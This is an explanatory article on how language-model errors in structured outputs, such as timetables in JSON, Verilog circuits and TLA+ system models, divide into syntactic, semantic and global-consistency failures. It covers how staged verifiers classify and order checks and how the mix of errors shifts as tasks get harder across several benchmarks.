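# How language model errors change with task difficulty when outputs must satisfy hard structural constraints

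## What is a hard structural constraint, and what are the three kinds of error?

Much of what language models write now goes to other programs instead of human readers, including circuit descriptions, work schedules, software and formal specifications. A compiler rejects a file over a misplaced comma that a person would overlook. Such outputs can break the grammar of their format, break a rule of the subject, or contain parts that are each valid but do not fit together. These errors need different remedies, so it matters which is most common and whether their proportions change as tasks get harder.

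Most language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and adds one token to the text. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discrete Diffusion Models* that because the model never revisits a token, it cannot fix an early choice that later text has turned into a mistake, unless a separate correction step is added. Diffusion models, the subject of their survey, instead start from a corrupted draft of full length and refine all positions over several rounds. Some of these still cannot revise earlier choices. Plain masked diffusion starts from blanks, and as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains,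 its training never teaches it to revise a position it has already filled.

### Hard and soft requirements

A hard structural constraint is a requirement that a program can check and that an output either meets or breaks, with no partial credit. School timetabling has clear examples. *Educational Timetabling* (Ceschia, Di Gaspero and Schaerf, 2022) defines hard constraints as those that a solution must always satisfy, and soft constraints as those that add penalties to a score that the solver tries to keep low. Its simplest examination problem has both. Two exams with a student in common cannot share a period, however good the rest of the timetable is. Exams that share students and sit close together add a penalty: with k shared students, 16k for exams one period apart, 8k for two, and so on down to k for five. Students can still sit all their exams under a timetable with a high penalty score.

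A task's wording often shows which constraints are hard and which are soft. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) restates classic scheduling problems in plain English. In one family of nurse rosters, the hard rules use "must", while the soft ones use "should avoid" and include a numerical weight.

Matters of taste, such as politeness, are even further from hard structural constraints. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) notes that programs usually judge them with a neural network that scores the whole text, because no formal rule captures them. For example, a sentence can be snarky without containing a snarky word.

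Benchmarks sometimes give partial credit for hard constraints. In *SYSMOBENCH*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe real software systems in TLA+, a formal language for systems in which many things happen at once. A TLA+ description is made up of "actions", each defining one kind of step. If every action parses by itself but the file as a whole does not, the file earns 50% for syntax. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 both scored exactly 50% on Etcd Raft, the code that keeps copies of a database in agreement. Partial credit is useful for ranking models, but both files failed the hard constraint. Neither could run, and the benchmark didn't test them any further.

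### One timetable, broken three ways

Suppose a school wants its weekly timetable in JSON, a common text format for data in which square brackets enclose a list and braces enclose a record with named fields. Three lessons might look like this:

```
[
  {"teacher": "Okafor",    "class": "7A", "room": 12, "day": "Mon", "hour": 9},
  {"teacher": "Okafor",    "class": "8B", "room": 15, "day": "Mon", "hour": 10},
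  {"teacher": "Lindqvist", "class": "7A", "room": 12, "day": "Mon", "hour": 10}
]
```

The school day runs from hour 8 to hour 16, and no teacher, class or room can have two lessons at once. The timetable above meets these constraints.

A syntactic error breaks the grammar of the output's format, so a program cannot parse it. Deleting the last square bracket, for example, makes a standard parser reject the whole file, including three lessons with nothing wrong in them.

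If we restore the bracket and move Okafor's second lesson from hour 10 to hour 27, the file parses, since 27 is a valid number in JSON, but no school day has an hour 27. This is a semantic error, in which the output parses but breaks a domain rule, and a program can detect the violation without running or simulating the whole output.

Finally, if the 27 is changed to a 9, Okafor teaches 7A in room 12 and 8B in room 15 at nine on Monday. This is a global-consistency error, in which the parts are legal but together do not meet the requirements. Each of the two entries is valid when checked alone, since the teacher and room exist and nine o'clock is a legal hour. Moving either lesson would fix the clash, so neither entry can be singled out as the wrong one. Ceschia and colleagues include the rule that a teacher must not meet two classes at once in their definition of high-school timetabling.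 An omission can have the same effect. If 7A needs four mathematics lessons a week and gets three, the timetable fails although every entry in it is correct.

The borders between these kinds of error are partly a matter of convention. AI companies offer "structured output" modes that use constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break a formal rule. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes how the provider first compiles a schema, a formal description of the expected fields, into a grammar. If the schema listed the legal hours, hour 27 could in principle break that grammar. The file would still be valid JSON, though, so hour 27 remains a semantic error if the border is JSON's own grammar.

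Some wrong outputs break no structural constraint. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that even models whose JSON matched the required schema more than 97% of the time got between 17% and 31% of the values wrong. If the school's notes list Lindqvist and the model writes Okafor at an hour when Okafor is free, the timetable may pass every check. Only a checker that has the right answer could detect the error. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) studied an intermediate case, JSON in which the values are correct but whole records are in the wrong place, as if a Monday lesson had ended up in Tuesday's list. The task stated its grouping rules explicitly, so a program could check the placement. Such misplacement belongs with the global-consistency errors because the records are intact and only their arrangement is wrong.

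### What makes a task harder

Difficulty has at least four meanings in this research: the size of the output, the depth of its nesting, the number of constraints that interact, and the rarity of the format in the model's training data. These don't necessarily increase together. The school could ask for forty lessons instead of three, or for lessons nested inside periods, inside days, inside weeks. It could also add part-time teachers who share a laboratory, or require the proprietary file format of an obscure scheduling package.

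Even size is an ambiguous measure of difficulty. Among the systems that Cheng and colleagues used, a spinlock, a simple device that makes parts of a program wait their turn, has 213 lines of source code, and the AI-written model of it has 151. The leader-election code of ZooKeeper, a coordination service for distributed systems, has 5,360 lines, but its model has only 141. The longer code led to a shorter model because a good system model leaves most of the code out. Deciding what to leave out is hard, and a line count does not measure that difficulty.

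Researchers can isolate depth more easily if they invent the language. In *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) gave models a grammar they had never seen and asked them to use it to write programs that steer a robot around a grid. The researchers could vary the nesting of loops and conditionals from 2 to 20 levels, with separate settings for branching, expression complexity and vocabulary. *RL-Struct* (2025) combined nesting depth and the number of required fields into one measure of schema complexity. The correlation between that measure and valid output was −0.65 for models fine-tuned on examples and −0.21 for the paper's own method, which adds reinforcement learning. The training evidently helped, but the combined measure doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of fields.

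*R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) supports treating interaction separately. Its scheduling problems have 200 levels of difficulty, and level k has exactly k rules of the form "task A must finish before task B starts". A model's breakpoint is the first level at which it solves fewer than seven of ten problems. With ordering rules alone, on problems with five layers of tasks, Grok 4 never reached a breakpoint and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one only at level 199. When the researchers added equipment downtime, time windows and pairs of tasks that must not overlap, the models reached breakpoints at levels 40 and 50. Jain and Wetter conclude that the main bottleneck is the interaction of constraints rather than the depth of the dependency graph.

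That seems right for those two models, with two reservations. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 got through all 200 levels of the mixed problems, and failed, at levels 49 and 95, only when the problems described a data-centre migration with scarce equipment such as a single forklift. Besides interacting, the added rules turn a problem that an algorithm can solve in linear time into an NP-complete one, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

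Counting constraints is a poor substitute. In 2026, Sharma and Sharma tested thirteen models without tools and told them to output only the final schedule. The table shows the average share of schedules that broke no hard constraint for three of the six problem families. The constraint counts are averages over each whole family.

| Problem family | Mean number of constraints | Valid schedules, easy tier | Valid schedules, hard tier |
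|---|---|---|---|
| Project scheduling with several modes per task | 740 | 33.0% | 5.8% |
| University timetabling | 157 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Nurse scheduling (NSPLib collection) | 30 | 27.9% | 28.7% |

University timetables have about a fifth as many constraints as the project schedules, but almost every model failed to solve them. Of the seven easy ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved two, GPT-5.5 solved one, and the other eleven models solved none. Seven problems per tier is a small sample, but the nurse schedules, with about 80 problems, also suggest that fewer constraints don't necessarily make problems easier. They have the fewest constraints, and the models did no better on the easy ones than on the hard ones.

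Rarity of format is the hardest of the four to measure, because outsiders seldom know what a model trained on. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) estimates it from public code and uses deliberately odd programming languages with between 340 and more than 60,000 times fewer repositories than Python. A rare language may still resemble a common one. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) suggests that similarity to Python may help models with Lua, and gives an example in MoonBit, a language with almost no public code, that a model could solve from its knowledge of similar languages. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) finds no positive correlation between how much people use a language and how well models write it. Its example is weak because Qwen2.5-14B failed nearly every task in both languages, solving 2.35% in PHP and 2.05% in Java on the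 first try.

The usual help with an unfamiliar format is few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples of the task in the prompt.

The invented robot language allows a cleaner comparison because its vocabulary can change while its structure stays the same. With nonsense words such as "v_xkqm" in place of "loop", and nesting up to ten levels deep, 21.5% of the programs Mimo-V2-flash wrote could be parsed. English keywords raised that to 24.5%, while giving every conditional an "else" branch lowered it to 13.0%. Li and colleagues found that, for this model at this depth, branching mattered much more than strange words.

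### The same words for different errors

Papers on these failures use the same terms to mean different things, especially "semantic". *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and defines its terms exactly. Let S be the text the model wrote, L(G) the set of all texts the grammar allows, and C a list of static rules.

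- The error is syntactic if S ∉ L(G).
- It is semantic if S ∈ L(G) but at least one rule in C is false of the parsed code.
- It is functional if S passes on both counts but the resulting circuit M does not satisfy the specification Φ, written M ⊭ Φ. Simulation against a set of tests reveals this.

The checks run in sequence, so each failed output gets one label. Liu and colleagues also divide functional errors by the model's reliability, not by the kind of mistake. They call an error "solvable" if the same model passed the same problem in any of its attempts, and "unsolvable" if it never did.

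Li and colleagues use "semantic" for their strictest test, which requires a program to have exactly the same syntax tree as the reference solution. A program that repeats an action 19 times fails this test if the instructions said (4 × 4) + 3 times, even though it does the right thing. Ahmed and colleagues use "semantic" for tone and topic, which are not hard structural constraints. The meaning of "functional" also varies. In the circuit study, it refers to a class of errors, while Li and colleagues call a program functional when it works and classify the corresponding failures under behaviour.

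| Kind of error | Circuit code (Liu and colleagues) | System models (Cheng and colleagues) | New grammars (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Syntactic | Syntax | Syntax |
| Semantic | Semantic | Runtime, in part | No separate level |
| Global-consistency | Functional | Rest of runtime; conformance; invariants | Behaviour; semantics, loosely |

Conformance means that recorded runs of the real system correspond to paths through the model. Invariants are properties that must always hold. For example, at most one process at a time can be in the protected section of a program, which is the same kind of rule as the one against double-booking.

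The match is loosest in the runtime row. A TLA+ model that compares two values of incompatible types breaks a type rule, so the error is semantic in nature, but in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark such mistakes surface only when a tool executes the model. Circuit code has the reverse problem. Verilog allows each wire at most one continuous driver, a source that sets the wire's value. Two drivers on one wire closely resemble one teacher in two rooms, since each may be legal on its own. Liu and colleagues still count this error as semantic because design tools catch it without simulation.

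Functional failures need not involve a clash between parts. In one of the study's examples, a counter should run from 0 to 9 and start again, but the model wrote a condition that resets it at 10 instead of 9, so the circuit shows one number too many. Correcting that one comparison repairs the circuit. In a similar case from Li and colleagues, a plus sign replaces a multiplication sign and the robot walks 21 steps instead of 20. Only a test of the whole artifact exposes either error, but both are local, like a lesson at hour 27. The functional and behavioural counts in these studies include both local errors and failures of coordination, so a rise in them does not by itself show that models are losing track of the whole.

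## How does a staged verifier sort errors, and why do cheap checks come first?

Researchers usually sort these errors with a staged verifier, a sequence of checks in which an output reaches the next check only if it passed the one before. The first check that rejects an output decides its error category, called its first-failure label. For the three kinds of error, the procedure looks like this:

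```
1. Parse the output.
   If it does not parse, label it "syntactic" and stop.
2. Check the parsed output against every domain rule.
   If it breaks one, label it "semantic" and stop.
3. Run, simulate or otherwise test the whole.
   If it misses a requirement, label it "global-consistency" and stop.
4. Label it "pass".
```

Each output gets exactly one label, so the shares add up to 100%. A timetable with a missing bracket and a lesson at hour 27 counts only as a syntactic error, because the verifier stops before it checks the hour. This is called masking, because the early failure hides any errors that later checks would have found in the same output.

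### The formal version for circuits

Liu and colleagues apply this procedure to Verilog, with their syntactic, semantic and functional errors as the three failure labels. If the model's text S parses, the parser builds an abstract syntax tree, AST(S), which records how the parts of the code nest inside one another. Each static rule c in the list C is a function that takes this tree and returns true or false. A semantic error means that

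c(AST(S)) = False for at least one c ∈ C.

The list has seven families of rules. One requires a module's connections to match its declared ports in name, direction and width. Another bans constructs that design tools cannot turn into hardware, such as timed delays. In one example, the model writes a flip-flop, a one-bit memory, in Verilog that parses but breaks a type rule because the code never declares the output as a register.

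If S passes every rule, design tools synthesize it, turning the code into a model of the hardware, M. M must satisfy a specification Φ, which in practice is a testbench, a program that feeds signals into the simulated circuit and checks the results.

A functional error counts as solvable if any of the model's K attempts at the problem passed, and as unsolvable otherwise. The same faulty circuit could therefore get either label, depending on the model's other attempts.

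Whether a problem counts as unsolvable also depends on K, the number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. For p = 5%, that is 60% with the ten attempts the researchers used in validation and 19% with the 32 they used in training. They acknowledge that a larger K could move problems from unsolvable to solvable, so their unsolvable rates are upper bounds.

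Elsewhere, however, they describe unsolvable errors as knowledge gaps that no amount of extra sampling can close. Ten failures cannot establish that, because even a model with a 26% chance of success per attempt fails ten times in a row about once in twenty. The validation runs also used a temperature of 0.2, which makes token choice less random, so a model that settled on a wrong approach probably tended to repeat it.

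Whether a problem counts as "unsolvable" also depends on the model. The 17 models in the main comparison together solved 150 of the 156 problems, although none solved more than 148 alone. One of the six problems that no model solved requires only eight flip-flops, which suggests that the problem's wording or its test could be at fault.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed every attempt at 10 of the 156 problems (6.4%), but only 4.2% of its outputs have the unsolvable label. The other outputs for those ten problems failed an earlier check, so they count as syntactic or semantic errors.

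### How often each label occurs

The share of outputs with a given label depends on every stage up to that point. Let h_k be the conditional failure rate at stage k: of the outputs that reach the check, the fraction that fail it. To fail first at stage k, an output has to pass stage 1, then pass stage 2, and so on up to stage k − 1, and then fail. Multiplying these probabilities gives

P(first failure at stage k) = h_k · (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_{k−1}).

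Let h_j be the probability that an output fails stage j, given that it passed all earlier stages. The probability of passing every stage is then the product of (1 − h_j) over all stages. Because each h_j is conditional on passing the earlier stages, this formula holds whether or not the errors are related.

Suppose that parsing rejects 20% of the outputs it receives, the domain rules reject 30% and simulation rejects 50%.

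| Stage | Outputs that reach it | Conditional failure rate | Outputs that fail here first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Domain rules | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Simulation | 56% | 50% | 28% |

The remaining 28% pass. Simulation is two and a half times as likely as parsing to reject an output that reaches it, but 28% of all outputs first fail at simulation, compared with 20% at parsing.

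Functional error rates calculated over all outputs can hide differences between models. In the Verilog tests, these rates were similar, at 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. But 29.3% of Gemini's outputs did not parse, against 2.4% of Claude's, so fewer of Gemini's reached simulation. Of the outputs that did, about 8.8% of Gemini's failed and 6.6% of Claude's.

### Four phases with partial scores

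Some benchmarks give more than a single label. Cheng and colleagues test each TLA+ system model in four phases and give a percentage score for each.

| Phase | What happens | Score | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A parser called SANY reads the file | 100% if the whole file passes, otherwise at most 50% | A score of 100% |
| Runtime | TLC, a model checker, explores the states the model can reach | Share of actions reached without a runtime error | No runtime errors |
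| Conformance | TLC compares the model with recorded runs of the real system | Share of the real code's logged actions that match | None |
| Invariants | TLC tests properties that should always hold | Share of properties that hold | None |

The partial score for syntax comes from a second round of parsing. The benchmark copies each action into a separate small file, adds the declarations it needs, and runs SANY on it. If n_c of n_t actions pass but the whole file does not, the score is half of n_c/n_t. GPT-5 scored 47.87% on the Etcd Raft code, which is what 45 passing actions out of 47 would give. The single-action files leave out how the actions depend on one another, so all of them can pass when the complete file fails.

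In the runtime phase, the score falls if there are actions that TLC never reaches, but only an error stops the evaluation. One of Claude Sonnet 4's models of Etcd Raft went on to the later phases with a runtime score of 25%, which implies that TLC had not reached three quarters of its actions.

Any model that runs goes through both of the last two phases, so the benchmark still tests the invariants when the model doesn't match the real system. TLC tests each invariant in a separate run, so one violation cannot hide another. This removes some of the masking, but only for models that passed the first two phases.

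The failures in this benchmark are not directly comparable with those in the Verilog study, where every output was a single attempt without feedback. Cheng and colleagues ran each system five times, kept the best model, and allowed up to three rounds of correction after compilation or runtime errors. The syntactic errors in their results are those that remained after correction and selection.

### Ordering checks by cost

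Besides sorting errors, staging saves time. Parsing a file typically takes a fraction of a second, while simulating a large design can take hours. A quick check that rejects bad outputs before a slow check runs is called a fast-fail filter.

Suppose check i takes c_i seconds and rejects a fraction r_i of outputs, and that the checks are independent, meaning that passing one does not change an output's chance of passing another. The expected time per output for three checks is

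c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)c₃.

This is lowest when the checks run in increasing order of c/r. To see why, take two neighbouring checks, A and B. Swapping them does not affect any other check, since the same fraction of outputs still reaches the rest. Running A first is cheaper if

c_A + (1 − r_A)c_B < c_B + (1 − r_B)c_A,

which simplifies to c_A/r_A < c_B/r_B. Any sequence that has two neighbours in the wrong order can therefore be improved by swapping them, until the whole sequence is sorted.

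The rule came to databases from job scheduling. Hellerstein and Stonebraker's *Predicate Migration* (1993) used it to order the conditions in a database query and credited it to 1956 work by W. E. Smith. The paper sorts conditions from lowest to highest by (selectivity − 1)/cost, where selectivity is the fraction of records that pass. This quantity equals −r/c, so it gives the same order as c/r. In the paper's example, a query looks for satellite maps from a particular week and channel with more than 1% snow cover. Measuring snow cover requires slow image analysis, so checking the week and channel first cut the running time from more than 20 minutes to about three seconds.

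Suppose that checking a model output takes 0.01 seconds for parsing, 1 second for the domain rules and 60 seconds for simulation, with the same rejection rates as before. Then c/r is 0.05 for parsing, 3.3 for the domain rules and 120 for simulation.

| Order | Expected time per output |
|---|---|
| Parsing, rules, simulation | 34.4 s |
| Rules, parsing, simulation | 34.6 s |
| Parsing, simulation, rules | 48.4 s |
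| Simulation, rules, parsing | 60.5 s |

Nearly all of the saving comes from simulating only 56% of the outputs. The order of the two quick checks before simulation hardly matters.

We can use the same reasoning to decide whether to include a filter. If the later stages take C seconds per output and would catch the same errors, a filter that takes c seconds and rejects a fraction r of outputs saves time only if c < rC. A one-second rule check before a 60-second simulation has to reject more than 1 output in 60, or about 1.7%.

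Some of the orders in the table are impossible in practice. A simulator cannot run text that does not parse, and most domain rules apply to the parsed code. Here the required order is also the fastest, but that isn't always true. Suppose a design must be compiled before a trial run. Compilation takes 30 seconds and rejects only 2% of outputs, while the trial run takes one second and rejects 60%. An optional analysis takes 60 seconds, rejects 50% and doesn't need the compiled design.

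Sorting the checks individually by c/r would put compilation, at 1,500, after the analysis, at 120. But compilation makes the very effective trial run possible. Together they take about 31 seconds and reject 61% of outputs, for a c/r of 51. Running the pair before the analysis takes 54.5 seconds per output, compared with 75.5 in the reverse order. Hellerstein and Stonebraker handle such cases with an algorithm by Monma and Sidney, which keeps a poorly ranked check directly before the better one that depends on it.

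### Checks that catch the same errors

The results of different checks on a model output are probably not independent. A correct output passes every accurate check, so passing one check is evidence that an output will pass the next. Two checks may also catch the same mistake, in which case the second adds little.

*Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) gives an extreme example of how inefficient sorting filters by rejection rate can be. The items are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, all equally common, and the ten filters take equally long. Nine identical filters let through only the numbers below 50, so each rejects 51%. The tenth lets through only the numbers from 50 up and rejects 49%. Sorting by rejection rate puts the tenth filter last, and an item goes through 5.4 filters on average. Putting the tenth filter second reduces this to 1.49.

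Babu and colleagues replace the overall rejection rate with the conditional one. At each position, their method chooses the check with the highest rejection rate per second among the outputs that have survived so far. Finding the best order is NP-hard when checks are related, but they prove that the order their method chooses takes at most four times as long to run as the best one. In their experiments, the method usually found the best order.

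The method requires an estimate of how often each check would reject outputs that an earlier check has already removed. The system gets this estimate by running the remaining checks on a random sample of rejected outputs. Someone studying model errors could do the same to find further errors in outputs that have already failed one check, at least when the first error doesn't stop the later checks from running.

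Different tests of AI-written programs often reject the same programs. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder model attempt problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming competition tasks. Discarding every program that failed the first test removed 88.9% of the output tokens. Requiring programs to pass ten tests raised this only to 93.4%. If the tests had been independent and equally strict, two of them would have removed almost 99%.

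### Do filters help in practice?

Orlanski and colleagues measured how much accuracy a faster verifier loses. Their models wrote 128 Python programs per problem, and the verifier had to pick a correct one. Running every test is slower than using a reward model, which here is a neural network trained to estimate from a program's text alone whether it is correct. The staged verifier discards programs that fail any of the first ten tests, then ranks the rest with the reward model. Accuracy is the chance that the top-ranked program out of 64 is correct.

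These are the results on CodeContests for the generator with 7 billion parameters and the larger of two reward models:

| Method | Accuracy | Programs checked per second |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 20.69% | 2.95 |
| Reward model only | 6.34% | 22.53 |
| Ten tests, then reward model | 18.06% | 65.80 |
| Ten tests, then the most common program | 17.12% | 120.93 |

The researchers report that staging was 11.64 times as fast as running all the tests across their experiments, with an average relative accuracy loss of 8.26% over several benchmarks. On CodeContests, the loss in the table is 2.6 percentage points, or about an eighth of the original accuracy.

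The filter made the reward model faster and more accurate because the two methods had different weaknesses. The reward model gave high scores to programs that looked right but contained small errors, such as using "/" where Python needs "//" for whole-number division. Running a single test exposes many of these errors. The last row suggests that the tests accounted for most of the accuracy, since choosing the most common surviving program was nearly as accurate and almost twice as fast.

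This differs slightly from the staged verifier described above because its last step is a guess instead of a stricter check. Running the full test suite on the survivors, which Orlanski and colleagues suggest as future work, would restore certainty.

Their grammar and style checks were much less useful. On average, the syntax check removed 1.30% of programs, and PyLint, a tool that looks for likely mistakes without running the code, removed 2.62%. On CodeContests, PyLint did not meet the condition c < rC. It took about 3.3 milliseconds per program and removed 5.4% of the tokens, which saved only roughly 1 millisecond because the smaller reward model took about 19 milliseconds per program. These timings come from different machines and are approximate, but throughput did fall, from 52.5 to 47.6 programs per second. A parser may be a far more useful filter for Verilog, because some models often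 get its grammar wrong.

*Structural Verification for Reliable EDA Code Generation without Tool-in-the-Loop Debugging* (Jayasuriya, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tests domain-specific checks on Python scripts that models wrote for OpenROAD, an open-source chip layout program. The usual approach, tool-in-the-loop correction, runs the script in OpenROAD, gives any error message to the model and tries again. The paper instead tries to find errors before running the script.

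Their system first has a language model turn the request into a graph of the objects that the script needs. To reach a net, which is a set of connected points on the chip, a script has to go from the design to a block and then to the net. The system then checks each script in four stages:

1. The script has to be valid Python.
2. It has to obtain its objects in an order that the graph allows.
3. The methods it calls have to match the retrieved OpenROAD documentation.
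4. A language model judges whether the script carries out the whole task. This stage runs only if the script passed the other three.

If a script fails, the system revises it, and OpenROAD runs only the final version.

With GPT-4.1-mini, 82.5% of the scripts ran successfully, compared with 76.0% for tool-in-the-loop correction, and OpenROAD runs per task fell from 1.77 to 1. Most of the benefit came from the structural checks. A version with only the checks on objects and their dependencies reached 79.2% and took 27.5 seconds per task, compared with 34.8 seconds for the full system.

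The 6.5-point difference could be due to chance. Judging by the total number of OpenROAD runs, the researchers tested their system on 120 tasks and the alternative on 140, which gives the difference a standard error of about 5 points. A script also counted as a success if it ran without an exception, crash or timeout, even if it did the wrong thing. Because both systems repair their scripts, the experiment compares two sources of feedback and does not isolate the effect of filtering.

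The results on longer tasks are more impressive. When requests consisted of several dependent steps, 30.0% succeeded without the checks and 70.0% with them. The baseline was a model with access to the documentation but no repair, so again the checks can't account for the whole gain.

### When a filter rejects good outputs

The calculations so far assume that a filter rejects only bad outputs. If it also rejects good ones, later checks cannot recover them, so the losses accumulate. Three filters that each reject 5% of good outputs together reject about 14% of them, if their errors are independent.

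In the chip-script experiment, the basic static check accepted every script that would have run, but only 50.8% of the scripts it accepted did run. That is also the overall success rate with this check alone, so the check seems to have rejected almost nothing. With the full four-stage verifier, 84.9% of accepted scripts ran, but the verifier rejected about 9% of the scripts that would have run.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how long it takes to produce another output. In the earlier example, 28% of the outputs were good. With all three checks in the fastest order, verification takes 123 seconds for each good output found. If we drop the rule check and let the simulation catch the same errors, the time rises to 171 seconds. If we keep the rule check but it wrongly rejects a tenth of the good outputs, the time is 130 seconds, which is still less than without the rule check.

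The rule check could reject up to 44% of the good outputs before it stopped saving time, but only if generating new outputs took no time. If the model takes a minute to write each output, the limit falls to 15%, and at five minutes it is about 4%.

These limits also assume that the filter's mistakes are random, so each new attempt has a fresh chance of passing. If the filter instead always rejects a particular legal construct, it will reject every correct solution to a task that requires that construct, no matter how many times the model tries.

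PyLint may have had a milder version of this problem. When Orlanski and colleagues used it to filter programs from their largest generator, it removed less than 8% of the tokens, but accuracy with the larger reward model fell from 12.86% to 8.90%. Removing only incorrect programs could not have lowered the chance that the top-ranked one was correct, so PyLint was probably discarding correct programs that the reward model had ranked highly.

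## Does the mix of errors change as tasks get harder?

The mix of errors does change as tasks get harder, but how it changes depends on the format. On some hard tasks, nearly every output parses but fails as a whole, while on others a growing fraction of outputs doesn't parse.

Researchers report changes in the mix of errors as shares or as rates per attempt, which are easy to confuse. A share is the fraction of errors that belong to one type, while a rate per attempt is the fraction of all outputs that have the error. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) compared the mistakes of seven models on the same programming problems. Type mismatches, such as passing text to a function that expects a number, made up 29.4% of GPT-oss:120b's compile errors in C++ and 22.9% of Qwen2.5 14B's, even though GPT-oss made 30 of these errors and Qwen made 569. A model can have a high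 share of one type of error simply because it makes few others.

### Ordinary programs

Nogueira and colleagues used 1,651 programming-contest problems at four levels of difficulty, with solutions in C++, Java, C and Rust. They collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, and used GPT-4.1-mini to label the causes. On 600 examples also labelled by two experts, 81% to 91% of its labels matched theirs exactly, depending on the language and the kind of error. The tested models included GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several small open models, but the researchers acknowledge that they left out the most recent models.

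The results by difficulty are shares of errors, not rates per attempt:

| Error | Stage | Level 0 (easiest) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | Compiling | 38.9% | 29.3% | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| Type mismatch | Compiling | 29.4% | 34.6% | 34.7% | 34.0% |
| Undeclared variable | Compiling | 4.4% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Index out of bounds | Running | 36.1% | 40.0% | 47.0% | 48.3% |
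| Wrong handling of input | Running | 25.8% | 14.9% | 12.1% | 10.9% |
| Numeric overflow | Running | 25.6% | 20.4% | 15.0% | 21.3% |
| Runaway recursion | Running | 2.1% | 6.1% | 10.8% | 7.6% |

A missing import means the program uses part of a library without loading it. All three compile errors in the table are semantic errors.

Nogueira and colleagues say the overall shifts "are not large", although they are statistically significant. They suggest that harder problems need more variables and function calls, which gives a model more chances to mismatch types or use a name it never declared.

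If we leave out missing imports, undeclared variables rise from 7% of the remaining compile errors at level 0 to 12% at level 2. Type mismatches stay at about the same share, with 48% at level 0 and 46% at level 3, so they rise as a share of all compile errors only because missing imports fall.

The clearest change in runtime errors is the growth of out-of-bounds errors. For example, one Java program reads the array element at position i − 2 when i is 1, which is position −1. Some of the other changes depend on the language. About 96% of the input errors were in Java and Rust. The usual input functions in C and C++ skip blank lines, so the same mistake tends to produce a wrong answer in those languages instead of a crash. Rust accounted for 85% of the overflow errors because it checks for overflow in debug mode, while the other three languages continue with a wrong number.

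The study leaves out programs that ran but gave wrong answers or ran out of time. Most failures of the program as a whole would be in those groups. The researchers also removed "syntax error" and "missing delimiters" from their list of categories, so a forgotten bracket has no label of its own. They conclude that complexity mainly increases failures to coordinate interacting parts. Their data show a modest shift from simple omissions to errors that depend on other parts of the program, but can't show how either compares with syntactic errors or wrong answers.

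Code complexity is also only one of several things that a contest's difficulty levels combine. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, one attempt at each of 865 tasks from four benchmarks. They measured the length, nesting, branching and number of function calls in the reference solutions. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the best of these measures accounted for 32% of the variation in how many models failed a task. On the other three benchmarks, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

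This is unsurprising for two of those three, HumanEval and MBPP, because all six models solved most of the tasks, which leaves few failures to explain. BigCodeBench-Hard is more informative. Its reference solutions are shorter than LiveCodeBench's, averaging 16 lines against 30, but all six models failed 51% of its tasks, compared with 20% on LiveCodeBench.

Sharifloo and colleagues inspected the 114 tasks that every model failed. The most common problem was a flawed or incomplete algorithm, followed by mistaking the task for a more familiar one. They also recorded 42 cases of bad formatting, such as digits without the quotation marks that the task required.

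Some tasks were hard only because their instructions were vague and their tests were strict. Llama 3.3 70B had the most failures on HumanEval and MBPP but the fewest on BigCodeBench-Hard, often because it followed instructions literally. Claude Sonnet 4 failed a task that asked for a loop over the addresses in a network because it skipped two addresses that programmers conventionally leave out. The study gives failure rates per attempt without breaking them down by stage, so it helps explain what makes a task hard but not how the mix of errors changes.

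### Models of real systems

Cheng and colleagues' benchmark of TLA+ system models covers a much wider range of difficulty. In 2025 they tested four language models on a spinlock and on Etcd Raft. The AI-written system models were 151 lines long for the spinlock and 385 for Etcd Raft. In the basic setup, the language model wrote the system model directly from the source code. In the translation setup, it translated the code statement by statement, and an agent organised the results into a system model.

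| Model | Spinlock, basic setup | Etcd Raft, basic setup | Etcd Raft, translation setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% conformance | 7.69% conformance | 15.38% conformance |
| GPT-5 | 80% conformance | Stopped at syntax | Stopped at runtime |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% conformance | Stopped at syntax | Stopped at syntax |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% conformance | Stopped at syntax | Stopped at runtime |

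These results describe only each model's best run, after any corrections, so they don't give shares of errors or rates per attempt. All four models wrote a spinlock that parsed and ran without errors. On Etcd Raft in the basic setup, three of the four never produced output that parsed, so failures shifted towards syntax as difficulty increased. Claude Sonnet 4's output did parse, but its conformance score is consistent with only one of 13 actions matching.

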